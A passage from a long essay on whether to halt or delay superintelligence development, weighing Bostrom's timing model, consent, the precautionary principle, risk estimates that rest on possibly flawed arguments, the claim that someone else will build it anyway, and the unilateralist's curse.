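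On LessWrong, a supporter of a pause replied that most of the list describes pauses that fail, and that a failed pause isn't necessarily worse for the world than racing ahead. That is true of some items, such as the work continuing elsewhere, but a sudden jump after years of hidden progress in chips could be more dangerous than steady development. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues guards against such a jump by restricting research as well as training.

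Bostrom is most comfortable with a leading company using its own lead to pause, because this needs no new authority and ends by itself. He is more wary of a government moratorium, and thinks a worldwide ban carries the greatest risk of becoming permanent. But he does not rule out international agreements. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced shortly before dangerous systems arrived, he thinks both countries might agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time, perhaps with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres were idle.

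### Killing 97% to extend the lives of 3%

Bostrom mentions in a footnote that his probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies when superintelligence arrives. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that, in the simple model, this makes a 97% chance that everyone dies as good as killing 97% of people for certain so that the remaining 3% can live for 1,400 years. Either way the average person gets 42 years, which is slightly better than 40. Almost everyone would find the second option monstrous. The commenter added that risking extinction is actually worse, because in the second option the surviving 3% could have children.

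Bostrom replied that the simple model only shows when life expectancy goes up, and that it would be misleading to call a 97% risk acceptable on that basis. His later models take more into account. He added that the bargain would leave people extremely unequal, and that actively killing part of the population might be morally different from letting technology advance.

The point about inequality is good, because a risk that everybody shares is fairer than sacrificing most people for the rest. The distinction between killing people and letting technology advance is harder to accept, because somebody has to decide to launch a superintelligence, and in Bostrom's models they know the odds when they do. The later models lower the risk at which people would launch, but they don't remove the problem. The commenter calculated that with a starting risk of 50%, falling by 5% a year, the basic timing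 model would have people launch at a risk of 32%. For the people included in the model, that is as good as killing 32% of them to extend the lives of the rest.

### Consent

A surgeon needs the patient's permission to perform a risky operation, and the same principle applies to other gambles with people's lives. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge with a family in the back seat. The jump would save five minutes but have a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. No sane passenger would agree, and jumping without asking would be worse than a bad bet, because the driver would be risking the family's lives without their consent.

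Bostrom could fairly answer that superintelligence might save far more than five minutes. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, also objects to who does the choosing. In *Full speed ahead!*, his response to Bostrom's paper, he complains that the paper never mentions consent. He admits that requiring everyone on Earth to agree, which would amount to a ban, is a bit much, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent first. He suspects that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of being killed in 2030 in exchange for a chance of living to 1,000.

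Jan Kulveit, another critic, objected on LessWrong that the paper treats the patient's own wishes as irrelevant. Bostrom partly answered this by writing that a patient makes the final decision but still needs someone to work out the risks and benefits, and that his analysis can inform whoever ends up deciding. He thinks the actual decision will probably come from a process that is neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate. This is a reasonable defence of weighing the risks and benefits, but it does not give anyone permission to act on the result.

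Other commenters argued about whether a forced halt would wrong people who had not agreed to it. One compared governments that block medical progress to a gunman who stops a surgeon from saving a patient. Another answered that slower progress is only a benefit forgone, and that a scientist who retires a year before discovering a cure has harmed nobody. A compulsory halt looks more like the gunman than the retirement, because it stops people who want to continue. But unlike the surgeon, who operates on one patient, the developers of a dangerous technology would impose its risks on everybody, including people who had refused them.

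Kulveit also objected that people want more than long and pleasant lives. They want their children to do well, they want the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that love for family can also be a reason to hurry, as it is for people with elderly parents. He conceded that a wish for the world to continue belongs in a separate analysis of how to reduce the risk of extinction. His calculation is therefore incomplete even on its own terms, since people now alive have that wish.

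### People who do not exist yet

Bostrom himself made the best-known argument for putting safety ahead of speed, in his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*. He considered how many happy lives an advanced civilisation could support if it spread through space. Every year of delay wastes resources that could have supported an enormous number of those lives. A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being and counts future people equally, might therefore seem obliged to hurry.

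Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion, because a delay loses only a small part of the future and extinction loses all of it. Suppose a civilisation can flourish for a billion years if it survives. Raising its chance of survival by one percentage point is then worth 1% of that future, or ten million years, and so can outweigh millions of years of delay. He still cites this result in his 2026 paper, where he says that even very long delays could in theory be best if they make catastrophe less likely.

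The two papers give nearly opposite advice because they count different people. The 2003 paper includes future generations, so the 170,000 people who die each day hardly affect its total. The 2026 paper does not count generations that might never be born. Häggström quotes Bostrom's 2013 claim that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. In 2016 Häggström wrote that the thought of politicians taking this claim literally made him "extremely uneasy", and he feels this even more strongly about the 2026 paper.

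Bostrom says he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He treats it as one of several considerations in a person's moral thinking, and argues that governments come closer to it than to caring equally about everyone who might ever live. The commenter habryka replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. He added that if earlier generations had reasoned the same way, they would have risked humanity's survival for remote chances of immortality, and there might be nobody left today.

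The answer changes even if people give future generations less weight than themselves. The commenter who corrected Bostrom's table also worked out how long people alive today would wait if they were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, they would wait 11 years instead of 8 months. Their life expectancy would drop from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch from about 19% to about 6%. If they were willing to give up half, they would wait at least 28 years in every case in Bostrom's basic table.

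## How to decide when the chance of catastrophe is unknown

Bostrom's timing model requires a starting risk, and nobody knows what it is. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* collects estimates for AI that range from about 1%, from two researchers who call themselves optimists, to near certainty, from Yudkowsky. The best choice under the model varies across that range from launching at once to waiting fifteen years or more.

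Decision theorists distinguish this problem from an ordinary gamble. In the terms of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, a roulette player faces *risk*, because she knows the possible outcomes and the probability of each. Someone who knows the outcomes but has no precise probabilities faces *uncertainty*, and someone who cannot list the outcomes faces *ignorance*. People can handle risk by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability. This method doesn't work without probabilities, and the precautionary principle is one proposal for what to do instead.

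### The weak and the strong precautionary principle

Governments adopted a weak version of the precautionary principle at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. Under the Rio Declaration, states facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use a lack of "full scientific certainty" as a reason to put off cost-effective measures against environmental harm. The principle was a response to past warnings that regulators had disregarded until it was too late, such as those about asbestos and lung disease.

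A stronger version of the precautionary principle dates from January 1998, when the Science and Environmental Health Network convened 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and treaty negotiators at Wingspread, the headquarters of the Johnson Foundation. The resulting statement, printed in the network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens human health or the environment, even if nobody has fully established cause and effect, and puts the burden of proof on the activity's proponents.

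The Rio version only stops governments from using scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay. A government could accept it and still do nothing by arguing that no available measure was cost-effective. The Wingspread version requires action, even if the harm is not serious or the measures are not affordable. The 2025 superintelligence statement resembles Wingspread because its signatories want a prohibition on development until scientists agree that it is safe.

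Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, considers the weak version of the precautionary principle trivial, because everyone already accepts that regulators need not wait for absolute proof. The asbestos record suggests that not everyone has accepted this. The philosopher Daniel Steel replies that the weak version limits how people may decide without determining what they decide.

### Sunstein's objection to the strong version

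Sunstein's more damaging objection is that the strong version forbids everything. He takes it to require regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. But regulation can create risks too. If a government bans a new drug because it might poison patients, others may die for lack of it. If a possible risk is enough to rule out a choice, the government can neither approve the drug nor ban it.

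Defenders of precaution call the objection that it leads to paralysis a straw man. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the objection assumes that any risk, however small, triggers the precautionary principle, and that acting and not acting are about equally risky. But most versions of the principle apply only to severe dangers, and in past cases one of the two risks was usually much larger than the other. The Wingspread statement also calls for decision-makers to examine every alternative, including doing nothing.

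Sunstein also attributes the principle's appeal to psychology. People tend to dislike losses more than they enjoy gains, so they notice what a new technology might take from them and overlook what they would miss without it. They also trust whatever seems natural, even though some natural things, such as tobacco, are harmful. This may well explain why some people like halts, but it is irrelevant to whether a particular halt is wise.

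The objection is right only in that precautions must not raise the total danger. This requirement is easy to meet when a precaution means giving up little. It is much harder to meet for AI, where Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, concludes that the precautionary principle probably gives little help. It argues that nobody knows enough to say whether AI's harms would be worse than losing its benefits.

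### Gardiner's conditions

Some philosophers have tried to defend the principle by restricting it to catastrophes. Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, say these versions are increasingly common and trace them to a 2006 paper by Stephen Gardiner.

Gardiner started from a rule called maximin, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Following it requires a ranking of the outcomes but no probabilities. The rule is far too cautious for everyday life. If one option yields a benefit of either 7 or 6 and another yields either 15 or 5, maximin selects the first, giving up a possible 15 to avoid a possible 5.

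Drawing on the political philosopher John Rawls, Gardiner therefore limited maximin to cases that meet four conditions:

1. Nobody can say how likely the outcomes are, or only very insecurely.
2. The people deciding care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The options that caution rules out have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

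His everyday example is insurance, where a household gives up a modest sum to rule out ruin.

*There is no core to precaution* argues that no single rule or formula can capture what precaution means, and that the varied practices of navigators fit people's judgements better. This is a reasonable warning against applying these conditions mechanically, but they are still useful for finding where two hard cases differ.

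Other rules also work without probabilities, and they can lead to the opposite choice. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagined a lake that is dying for reasons nobody fully understands. Adding iron acetate might save it, but would harm the land animals that drink there. He valued the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5.

| | Only iron would save the lake | The lake will recover anyway | The lake will die anyway |
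|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Maximin favours doing nothing, because its worst outcome is −12, compared with −17 for adding iron. Under a rival rule, minimax regret, people choose the option that minimises the largest gap between what they get and what they could have got. That gap is 5 points for adding iron and 7 for doing nothing, so this rule favours adding iron. Its supporters like it because it counts forgone benefits. Hansson prefers maximin because he thinks precaution means avoiding the worst. Someone who gives up on probabilities therefore still has to decide how much forgone benefits matter, which is the question Gardiner's second condition raises.

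### Mirror bacteria and superintelligence

| Condition | Mirror bacteria | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| No reliable probabilities | Met | Met |
| Little to gain beyond the guaranteed minimum | Met | Disputed |
| Unacceptable alternatives | Met | Met |
| Realistic threat | Met | Probably met |

Nobody has built a mirror bacterium or a superintelligence, so there is no record of accidents from which to estimate the probability of catastrophe. For AI, estimates range from 1% to near certainty, which shows how unreliable they are. The third condition is also easy to judge, because an unstoppable infection of people, animals and plants would be unacceptable, and so would human extinction.

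People disagree more about whether the threats are realistic. The danger from mirror bacteria is inferred from known features of immune systems, though nobody can test it on actual mirror bacteria. The argument about superintelligence has more steps, and some critics consider it speculation. But many of the people best placed to dismiss it have not done so, and *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that the probabilities they give are very far from tiny. A large share of the field's researchers put the chance at 10% or more, which is too high to dismiss as fantasy.

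Mirror bacteria and superintelligence differ on the second condition. The main proposed use for mirror bacteria is to produce mirror-image molecules for medicines, but chemists can make many such molecules without a living cell, so a world that never creates the bacteria would lose a convenience. The political philosopher Catriona McKinnon makes a similar comparison for climate change, where the worst result of unnecessary precaution is wasted money and the worst result of neglect is a planet on which people can barely survive. Halting superintelligence could mean losing far more than money, because people now alive might miss out on centuries of life if Bostrom is even partly right about ageing.

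*Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* argues that maximin runs into serious trouble when eliminating the worst case would also eliminate large benefits or "miracles", and names artificial intelligence as a problem to which this may apply. So Gardiner's rule supports a ban on creating mirror bacteria fairly directly, but it does not settle what to do about superintelligence. That does not mean developers may go ahead. People would still have to weigh the gains against the danger, with poor estimates of both.

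Supporters of a halt can try to meet the second condition in two ways. The first is to argue that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. The economist Jonathan Aldred reads the condition this way, and Jonas would have agreed. But this makes the size of the possible gain irrelevant. Surgical patients accept a small risk of death for a large benefit, and supporters of a halt would have to explain why humanity may not do the same.

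The other way to meet the condition is to reduce the benefits lost by halting. A temporary halt makes the condition much easier to meet because it only postpones the benefits, although people who are already old or ill may not live to receive them.

The halt must also guarantee the minimum. If another country would build a superintelligence anyway, extinction is the worst case with or without the halt, so maximin gives no reason to prefer halting over continuing, or the reverse.

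*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for focusing on the worst case. One is that the probabilities are unclear, and the other is that bad outcomes deserve extra weight even when the probabilities are known. If experts one day agreed that the risk from superintelligence was 10%, the first reason would no longer apply, but people could still reject that risk for the second.

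### When tiny probabilities take over

A rule for avoiding possible catastrophes can end up applying to every catastrophe anyone can imagine. Neil Manson, whose story about emissions cuts leading to nuclear war appeared in the discussion of Jonas, thought such a rule had the same flaw as Pascal's wager. Pascal advised believing in God out of prudence, but for all anyone knows, God punishes people who do that and rewards those who follow the evidence.

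Arguments that do use probabilities have a related weakness, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging. If the claimed harm is large enough, even a minute chance of it outweighs all ordinary considerations, so whoever claims the largest harm can dictate what everyone else does. Bostrom's 2013 claim about the value of lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is open to this objection. The objection mostly doesn't apply to the case against superintelligence, because its supporters claim a risk of several per cent or more.

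The usual limit on precaution is Gardiner's fourth condition, that the threat must be a realistic possibility. Jeroen Hopster, a Dutch philosopher, observes that scholars of the precautionary principle seem to agree on this even if they agree on nothing else. David Resnik, an American bioethicist, suggests judging a threat as scientists judge a hypothesis, by its coherence, simplicity, explanatory power and resemblance to things that have already happened.

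These tests exclude Manson's story, which depends on a string of unsupported political guesses. They might not have excluded grey goo in 2000, since Drexler's replicators were a coherent idea and resembled real bacteria. The tests also require some judgement about likelihood, which maximin was supposed to avoid, because it is hard to call a threat realistic without a rough idea of how probable it is.

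*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) offers another limit. Nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. But we know of no way it could, and *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to do so, so the two fears cancel out. They stop cancelling once somebody describes a mechanism that would make only one of the two choices dangerous.

### Could an atomic bomb ignite the atmosphere?

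In the summer of 1942, at a small meeting on nuclear weapons in Berkeley, Edward Teller asked what the heat of an atomic explosion would do to the air. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, explained the worry in a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Two nitrogen nuclei might fuse and release enough energy to make others fuse, until the reaction had spread through the whole atmosphere. Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to take the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton.

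Bethe checked the idea and found it "just incredibly unlikely". Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin later worked it out in detail. They compared the energy that fusion would add to a mass of hot air with the energy that the air would lose as radiation, and deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. At the worst point they did so by a factor of only about 1.6, but no bomb could heat enough air to reach that point.

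They wrote their report in 1946, the year after the first test, and it stayed classified until 1973, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. They concluded that there was no reason to expect the reaction to spread, but called further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory basis in experiment.

The date may explain a conflicting story. Jason Matheny, when he was director of the Georgetown University research centre CSET, wrote that physicists did not show that ignition was impossible until after the test, and that by one account Enrico Fermi had put the chance as high as 10%. Bethe insisted that the question was settled before the test, and remembered Fermi jokingly taking bets on it to relieve the tension.

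The best-known number comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck. She reported that Compton said he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Bethe rejected this in 1976: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He believed that Buck had misunderstood Compton and that Compton had never seen the calculations.

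Nautilus adds that many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, which casts doubt on how much of the interview took place. But AI Impacts notes that Compton lived for another three years and never disputed the article. Horgan gives the odds as one in three million, a ninth of Buck's figure. At best, then, three in a million was a limit that Compton set, and it is unlikely to be a probability that any physicist calculated. With 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that limit would have meant accepting about 7,000 expected deaths.

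Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, credits the physicists with taking the danger seriously but criticises the conditions in which they checked it. Secrecy prevented outside review, and the scientists wanted their country to have the bomb. Ord suggests that the project could have asked a "red team" to make the strongest case against going ahead, and a separate group to repeat the analysis independently.

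### A risk estimate is only as good as its argument

Suppose the physicists really had reported a risk of three in a million. Ord and colleagues point out that a figure like this is the probability of catastrophe *if the argument behind it is sound*. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the soundness of the argument. The full probability is

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*) × *P*(not *A*).

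If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk is 1 in 100 if it is, then

*P*(*X*) = 0.000003 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000013,

or 13 in a million. Ten of those 13 come from the possibility of a mistake. Had the physicists declared ignition impossible, the answer would still have been 10 in a million, so the dispute between Buck and Bethe hardly affects it.

The two added numbers are guesses, and the result depends heavily on them. The table shows the full risk, in chances per million, for a stated risk of three in a million.

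| Chance that the argument is flawed | Risk of 1 in 1,000 if flawed | Risk of 1 in 100 if flawed | Risk of 1 in 10 if flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.1 | 4 | 13 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 13 | 103 |
| 1 in 100 | 13 | 103 | 1,003 |

There is some evidence on how often scientific arguments fail. One analysis of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if all of them received the scrutiny that the top journals do, and many flawed papers never get retracted. Ord and colleagues divide the possible failures by where they occur:

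- **Theory.** Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it from within.
- **Model.** The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing. It supplied much of the energy, the explosion was about three times as large as expected, and fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.
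- **Calculation.** NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

Castle Bravo is the most troubling of these cases for the ignition story, because many experts from the same institution made the error on a related problem after years of further study.

Particle colliders provided a test of the method. One safety analysis for a collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, put the risk of a planet-destroying reaction below two in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance that something was wrong, far more than the stated risk. Part of the case for safety was that natural collisions in space had not destroyed the Earth. In 2005, after the machine had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival was weaker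 evidence than it seemed, because people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, however rare such planets were.

When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this, they still found a risk below one in a trillion per year. The machine was safe even though the original argument was flawed, which shows why the chance of catastrophe *given* a flaw matters so much, and why 1 in 100 may be far too high for a speculative danger. Ord and colleagues admit that hardly anyone knows what value to give this chance, but they reply that anyone who wants a very low number should have to argue for it. That puts the burden of proof back on the people running the experiment.

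Calculating an even smaller probability of catastrophe does not help when the argument behind it is much more likely to be wrong. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a disaster at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, far smaller than the chance that some assumption behind it was wrong. A second, independent argument helps much more. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million, and the 10 in a million from the earlier example falls to 0.01 in a million. Arguments from the same small group of experts are rarely that independent.

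The correction works differently for superintelligence. It raises very low estimates, because almost any error in them would make the true figure higher. An estimate of 10% could be wrong in either direction, so the correction gives no reason to raise it. The correction will matter more if a developer claims to have made the risk very small. Suppose a company states a risk of 1 in 10,000, but there is a 1% chance that its safety argument is flawed, and the risk is 10% if it is. The total risk is then about 11 in 10,000, and the company could lower it more by having outsiders look for flaws in the argument than by refining the estimate.

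### How far ahead people can see

All these methods assume that people can describe the danger reasonably well. In an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the philosopher Seth Lazar considers when they can. Some people wrongly expected AI-generated text and images to destroy democracy by themselves, and others wrongly expected online recommendations to confine everyone to opinions they already agreed with. Lazar blames both errors on the habit of predicting a technology's effects from its internal properties alone, and he finds the same habit in much of the theory of existential risk from AI.

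His remedy is for researchers to make conditional claims rather than predict what AI will do to the world. He wants them to ask which hazards would become more likely, given today's institutions, if plausible extensions of today's systems acquired some ability. He calls the range of cases they can reasonably understand this way the "technological horizon". He thinks speculation beyond it has few rules and is usually a poor guide to action. Such speculation also leaves people no way to influence the imagined systems, short of shutting down AI research altogether.

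Lazar suspects that transformative AI, which would rapidly change nearly every part of society, lies within the horizon. He expects today's leading AI companies to build it from systems broadly similar to current ones, while society's main institutions remain largely unchanged. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept much of this and still deny that lessons from today's systems will carry over. They think the important part of the future lies over the horizon, and the only option Lazar leaves for that case is the one they already favor. Lazar's argument depends on future systems resembling today's, which becomes less safe to assume as AI systems take over more of AI research.

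*Precaution and governance of emerging technologies* (2016) argues that precaution need not mean hostility to science, as critics often suspect it does. Gregory Kaebnick of the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, and several colleagues published the paper in *Science*. It concerns gene drives, genetic changes that spread through a wild population faster than ordinary inheritance would allow. A gene drive might eliminate the mosquitoes that carry a disease, or it might damage an ecosystem. Kaebnick and his colleagues wanted measures aimed at specific worries, such as unintended changes to an organism's genome, rather than a moratorium on all the research. They imagined a route to release with "flashing red lights, checkpoints, and off ramps rather than barricades".

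This kind of precaution suits a technology that researchers can test in stages, because they can use the results of each stage to decide whether to continue. It also suits research on the components of mirror life, provided that the last stopping point comes before anyone makes a living cell. To use it for superintelligence, developers would need to know which checkpoint was their last chance to stop.

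## Whether someone else will build it anyway

Even developers who knew where to stop might see no point in stopping if a rival would build the same thing. People who say that someone else will build a technology anyway may mean that it is inevitable in the long run, that a particular rival will build it soon, or that their own refusal would change nothing. These claims need different evidence, and a person can accept any of them and still have a duty to hold back.

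### Inevitable in the long run

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that AI agents able to replace workers entirely are certain to arrive because they will be so useful. On their view, people can only choose whether to hasten this or wait for others to do it. They published the essay through their company, Mechanize, which wants to automate the whole economy.

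The usual evidence for such claims is that several people often invent the same thing independently. *Progression of the Inevitable* lists five inventors of the electric telegraph, four of photography, and two scientists who predicted Neptune in the same year. Cases like these suggest that an invention rarely depends on one person once the groundwork exists. But the list provides little evidence about an invention that many experts fear, because it contains only things that people did invent or discover, and hardly anyone was trying to hold them back.

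In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace of AI Impacts (2022) looks at technologies that people had reasons to avoid and points out that societies often leave valuable ones alone for decades. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Very different countries have avoided cloning humans without explicitly agreeing to. Progress can be slow even when nobody objects. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

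So usefulness alone does not make a technology arrive quickly. All these technologies may still arrive eventually, and few of Grace's examples offered a military advantage comparable to the one governments expect from superintelligence.

*On Inevitability*, a 2026 essay, objects to the word "inevitable" because it covers the whole future of humanity. Almost anything will happen in that much time, so it doesn't follow that people should build superintelligence today, just as the certainty of death is no reason to stop seeing a doctor. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago replies to Mechanize that people can still favour some technologies over others. If he is right, long-run inevitability is an argument against Joy's permanent relinquishment but not against a delay, which could give people time to prepare defences.

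### A rival close behind

Whether a rival will soon build the technology depends on who the rival is, how far behind it is, and whether it could build the technology without copying. Koepsell imagines a physicist who thinks of a way to double the yield of a hydrogen bomb and expects others to find it too, perhaps five years later. If the physicist says nothing, the world gets about five years without the bigger bomb. Governments could use that time to negotiate a ban, though they might not.

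With AI, the disagreement is over how much the rivals depend on each other. Amodei expects authoritarian states to keep developing it whatever the democracies do, while the AI Futures Project thinks Chinese developers rely heavily on copying American work. If so, American companies are partly responsible for the progress of the rival they say they have to stay ahead of.

### Whether one refusal makes a difference

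The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the claim that "it would make no difference if I do it". *Making No Difference* (2019), a set of Pomona College course notes, gives the example of someone who thinks it would be better if nobody worked on chemical weapons, but takes a job in a weapons laboratory because another scientist would otherwise fill it.

Refusing a job usually changes something, even if someone else takes it. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, explains that comparing yourself only with your replacement is too simple, because replacements form a chain. The scientist who takes the weapons job in your place leaves another post empty, somebody else leaves a third post to fill it, and so on. The refusal affects every job in the chain, and the weapons laboratory may get a less able scientist.

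Refusals can also encourage more refusals. Glover called such effects "spirals". Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) gives his example of a political party that loses support because it is already losing support. A few well-known scientists leaving a field could start a similar decline.

There can be reasons to refuse even when refusing changes nothing. Glover discussed the idea that it is sometimes unfair not to do one's part, whatever the result. In *Carbon leakage and the argument from no difference*, Rendall (2015) argues that even if the no-difference argument justified continued high emissions by rich countries, it would not excuse business as usual. People who profit from a harm may owe something to its victims, even if the harm would have happened without them.

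AI companies often add that the world is safer if they build superintelligence than if a less careful rival does. This contradicts the claim that their choice makes no difference. It also requires evidence that their version would be safer and that their work doesn't speed up everyone else's.

### Koepsell on the responsibility of scientists

Another traditional reason for scientists not to refuse is that they only discover facts, while engineers and politicians decide how to use them. Koepsell calls this supposed separation the "scientific firewall". The argument is most persuasive for dual-use research, such as the physics that led to both nuclear bombs and nuclear power. Koepsell replies that almost anything has two uses. A nuclear bomb could dig a canal, and ice-nine could provide a skating rink in summer. So the fact that something has a good use doesn't settle whether a scientist should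 investigate or publish it.

He takes the danger of censorship seriously and thinks policing scientific inquiry would be tricky at best and Orwellian at worst. But people often condemn conduct they would not want to outlaw. A lawyer who lies has done wrong even if nobody suffers for it. Similarly, a scientist can have a duty to leave a subject alone even if no official has the power to enforce it.

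Koepsell finds a model for this duty in medical research. American rules for experiments on people rest on three principles from the Belmont Report:

- **Respect for persons.** Researchers must treat people as ends in themselves, never merely as tools.
- **Beneficence.** The research must aim to do some good beyond satisfying curiosity.
- **Justice.** Researchers must protect vulnerable people, such as children and mistreated minorities.

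Koepsell would apply all three to humanity as a whole, because an experiment can do far more harm to people outside the laboratory than to those taking part. But he does not explain how everyone could consent to an experiment, and consent is central to the medical rules.

Koepsell applies the wider principles to smallpox research. In 2000 and 2001, American researchers gave monkeys massive doses of the virus until some developed an illness resembling the human one, which might help in testing treatments. He thinks the experiments would arguably have met the Belmont principles if smallpox had still been spreading in nature. But the only threat came from stocks that governments had kept, partly because scientists had asked them to. He considers it circular to justify the research by a danger that scientists had helped preserve.

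This is a fair criticism of the decision to keep the virus. It is a weaker objection to later work on treatments, because people might need them regardless of whose fault the danger was.

### The "eventual fallacy" and Koepsell's rule

Koepsell calls the argument from inevitability the "eventual fallacy." The argument is that someone will eventually invent the dangerous thing and misuse it, so well-meaning scientists should investigate it first. This assumes that these scientists do mean well, that others would make the discovery, and that the discoverers could contain it. Given infinite time, the argument would justify research into anything.

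He accepts that there are sometimes good reasons to go first, and offers a rough rule for finding them. *R* is the risk, *L* is the likelihood that somebody else will discover and use the thing, and *P* is the potential benefit from investigating it now. A scientist can make a moral case for the research only if

*L* + *P* > *R*.

| | *R* | *L* | *P* | *L* + *P* | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
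| Ice-nine | 100 | 99 | 0 | 99 | Refrain |
| Smallpox, after its eradication | 90 | 70 | 10 | 80 | Refrain |

Ice-nine scores zero for benefit because it has no cure. Smallpox scores 10 because good vaccines already exist, although research might produce new ones for modified strains. Koepsell adds that scientists must not raise *L* by publishing what they know, unless the benefits are great enough.

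The rule's basic flaw is that it adds quantities of different kinds. *L* is a probability and *P* is an amount of good, so the total depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. If Koepsell had scored benefits out of 300 instead of 100, the 10 for smallpox would have become 30 and the research would have passed.

A worse problem is that the rule counts a rival's likely success in favour of research that protects nobody. Suppose a weapon has a risk of 90, a 95 per cent chance of independent discovery and no possible defence. The rule permits the research, because 95 + 0 is more than 90, even though a second laboratory only adds another place from which the weapon could escape. Ice-nine fails by a single point, and Koepsell says that its *L* would grow to 100 given enough time. He tries to prevent this by asking for evidence of a specific threat, such as a known terrorist project, but adding the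 two numbers would still be wrong.

Multiplying works better. Let *L* be the chance that someone else causes the catastrophe, *q* the share of the harm that the research would prevent, and *r* the amount by which the research itself raises the chance of the same catastrophe. If these are the only effects, the research reduces the expected harm when

*L* × *q* > *r*.

For ice-nine, *q* is zero, so the research can't be justified, however close a rival is to making it. For smallpox, Koepsell's scores give 0.7 × 0.1, or 7%, so research would be justified if it raised the chance of an outbreak by less than 7 percentage points. But his score of 70 reflects the chance that Russian stocks have reached other hands, and few people who had the virus would use it. If the chance of an attack were 1%, the research could add no more than 0.1 percentage points of risk. Whether the research is justified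 therefore depends on how safe the laboratory is. Koepsell's *R* hardly takes this into account, because it mostly measures how bad an outbreak would be.

### The unilateralist's curse

Someone else is more likely to act when many people could, even if all of them mean well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) analyse this in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Suppose 20 laboratories could each release a harmful organism, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one releases it is

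1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

With 100 laboratories, the chance would be over 99%. The laboratories may be right on average, but the most optimistic one decides for everybody. Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value.

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner who imported one or two dozen rabbits into Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so but had not. Austin expected the rabbits to do little harm, but they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

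The 64% figure falls if the laboratories tend to make the same mistakes. If they all relied on the same safety study, they would all be right or all be wrong, and the chance of a release would be 5%. Real laboratories are probably somewhere in between, since they read the same journals but judge the evidence differently.

The curse also affects decisions that any one participant can block. The country that most underrates the danger can block a moratorium if every country has to ratify it. Once a moratorium is in force, the country that most overrates the danger can keep it in place if ending it requires unanimous agreement.

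Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" and suggest several ways to follow it. Under the principle, people acting for the common good should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel out the bias.

The simplest approach is to share evidence and discuss it. But discussion takes time, people may still disagree afterwards, and the evidence itself may be dangerous to share, as with the recipe for a virus.

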